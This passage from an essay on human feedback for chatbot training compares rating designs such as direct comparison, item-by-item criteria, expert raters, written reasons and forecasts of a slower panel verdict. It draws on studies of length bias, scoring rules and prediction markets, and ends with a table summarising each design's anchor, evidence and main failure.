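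Length explains part of the success of direct comparison. The higher-quality answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always chose the longer answer would have been right almost every time. To test the effect of length, the researchers kept the best answers and had Claude lengthen the answers paired with them. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of the altered pairs and chose the best answer in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3%.

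A simple way to separate the two influences is to suppose that length helps the longer answer by L percentage points and that everything else helps the best answer by Q. Then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7,

which gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. About two-thirds of the original advantage went with length, and the lawyers would have chosen the best answer 57% of the time if the lengths had been equal. However, a longer legal analysis may cover more of what a client needs, and rewriting an answer to make it longer could also make it better. The lawyers might therefore have been partly right to change their minds.

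The researchers reversed the lengths only for direct comparisons, so they didn't find out whether the change would have affected scoring by criteria. A company would most want to know this, since the main reason to use criteria is to keep surface cues from influencing ratings.

Direct comparison can also miss specific faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a model revised answers with or without a user's feedback. Revisions made without the feedback fixed fewer of the problems the user had raised, but an AI judge still preferred them in side-by-side comparisons in most settings. A checklist that included the user's complaint would have counted against these revisions. Human judges might choose differently.

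The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had a median of ten years' experience, and reversing the lengths still changed many of their choices. Expertise should help most when a rater has to recognize an error, such as the ocean explanation. Expert raters also cost more, and the study values its 242 hours of lawyers' time at about $48,500. If the company judges experts by how often they agree with each other, they still have a reason to guess what the others will say.

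The case for written reasons is weaker. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite a study by Dow and colleagues in which crowdworkers did better work after assessing it themselves or getting an expert's assessment. This is encouraging, but the study doesn't test whether writing reasons stops raters from predicting approval. Raters would probably benefit most from having to write down the evidence before choosing, instead of justifying a choice afterwards. In the sky example, the form could require them to state what each answer says causes the color and whether a source supports it. Writing reasons takes time, and raters may learn which ones the reviewer likes.

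Scoring by criteria has a similar weakness, because raters can form an overall impression first and then fill in the scores to match it, which researchers call a halo effect. They can also learn which scores a reviewer expects. Criteria still have an advantage over a bare choice, because a reviewer can check a particular score against the answer.

### Predicting a slower verdict

Most of these checks are too slow to use on every answer. A company could ask raters to quickly predict what a careful panel would decide after, say, an hour of checking, then send a random sample of the answers to such a panel. Raters wouldn't know which answers the panel would judge, so they would have reason to be careful with every answer.

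The company could penalize raters by the squared difference between their forecast and the result, which is 1 if the panel prefers the scattering answer and 0 otherwise. A rater who thinks the panel has a 73% chance of preferring it expects a penalty of 0.197 for saying 73%, 0.25 for saying 50%, and 0.27 for saying 100%. Raters therefore do best by reporting what they expect. Unlike the Bayesian truth serum, this rule doesn't depend on what raters believe about other raters.

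The closest test is a randomized study by Karger and colleagues, in which participants tried to predict superforecasters' answers. The superforecasters spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, while the participants spent 44. The participants were in effect predicting a slower and better-informed judgment, and they were as accurate as people rewarded for being right. However, the study tested forecasts of numbers, not judgments of writing.

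Astral Codex Ten describes a way to extend this idea over decades with a chain of prediction markets. A market today predicts the price of a market five years from now, which predicts the price of a later one, and so on until the last market predicts the actual answer. A rating project could build a shorter chain, in which a one-minute rater predicts the judgment of a ten-minute reviewer, who predicts the judgment of an expert panel. The ratings would still depend on the panel's judgment. If the panel favors confident prose, the rater and the reviewer have a reason to score it highly too.

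An AI model trained to predict the panel's verdicts could replace most of the raters, but its predictions may get worse as the chatbot changes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem. One model proposed ways to improve other models, and a fixed second model predicted how well each proposal would work. The predictions were useful early in training but became less reliable as the proposals changed. A panel would therefore have to keep judging new answers throughout training.

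The table compares the designs by their anchor, meaning whatever keeps the ratings tied to the merits.

| Design | Anchor | Best evidence | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | Forecasts by a group known to be careful | Karger and colleagues: predicting experts worked as well as accuracy scoring on the main measure | The group shares a mistake, or forecasters ignore what only they know |
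| Hindsight feedback | Results of following the answer | Liang and colleagues: regret fell from 64% to 23% | Many false answers have no visible result, and a simulator can be wrong |
| Known questions with feedback | An answer key | Hettiachchi and colleagues: accuracy rose by 7.5% on a factual task | Raters learn the key-writer's taste or do just enough to pass |
| Occasional trusted checks | An evaluator's careful judgment | Gao and colleagues: a proof that they need fewer checks than combinations with peer prediction | Raters learn the evaluator's tastes |
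| Independent first ratings | Each rater's own reading | *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*: the first speaker had no detectable influence | Raters still share the cues in the answer itself |
| Written reasons | Evidence that a reviewer can check | Indirect evidence that self-assessment improves crowd work | Raters find reasons for a choice they have already made |
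| Item-by-item criteria | A list of specific requirements | *JudgmentBench*: criteria did worse than direct comparison, but nobody tested them with lengths reversed | The list misses what matters, or an overall impression decides every score |
| Expert raters | Knowledge of the subject | *JudgmentBench*: lawyers usually chose the better answer, but less often when it was shorter | Experts follow shared cues or guess what other experts will say |
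| Forecasts of a slower verdict | A panel with time to check | Karger and colleagues: a close parallel, using numerical forecasts | Raters learn the panel's habits, including its mistakes |
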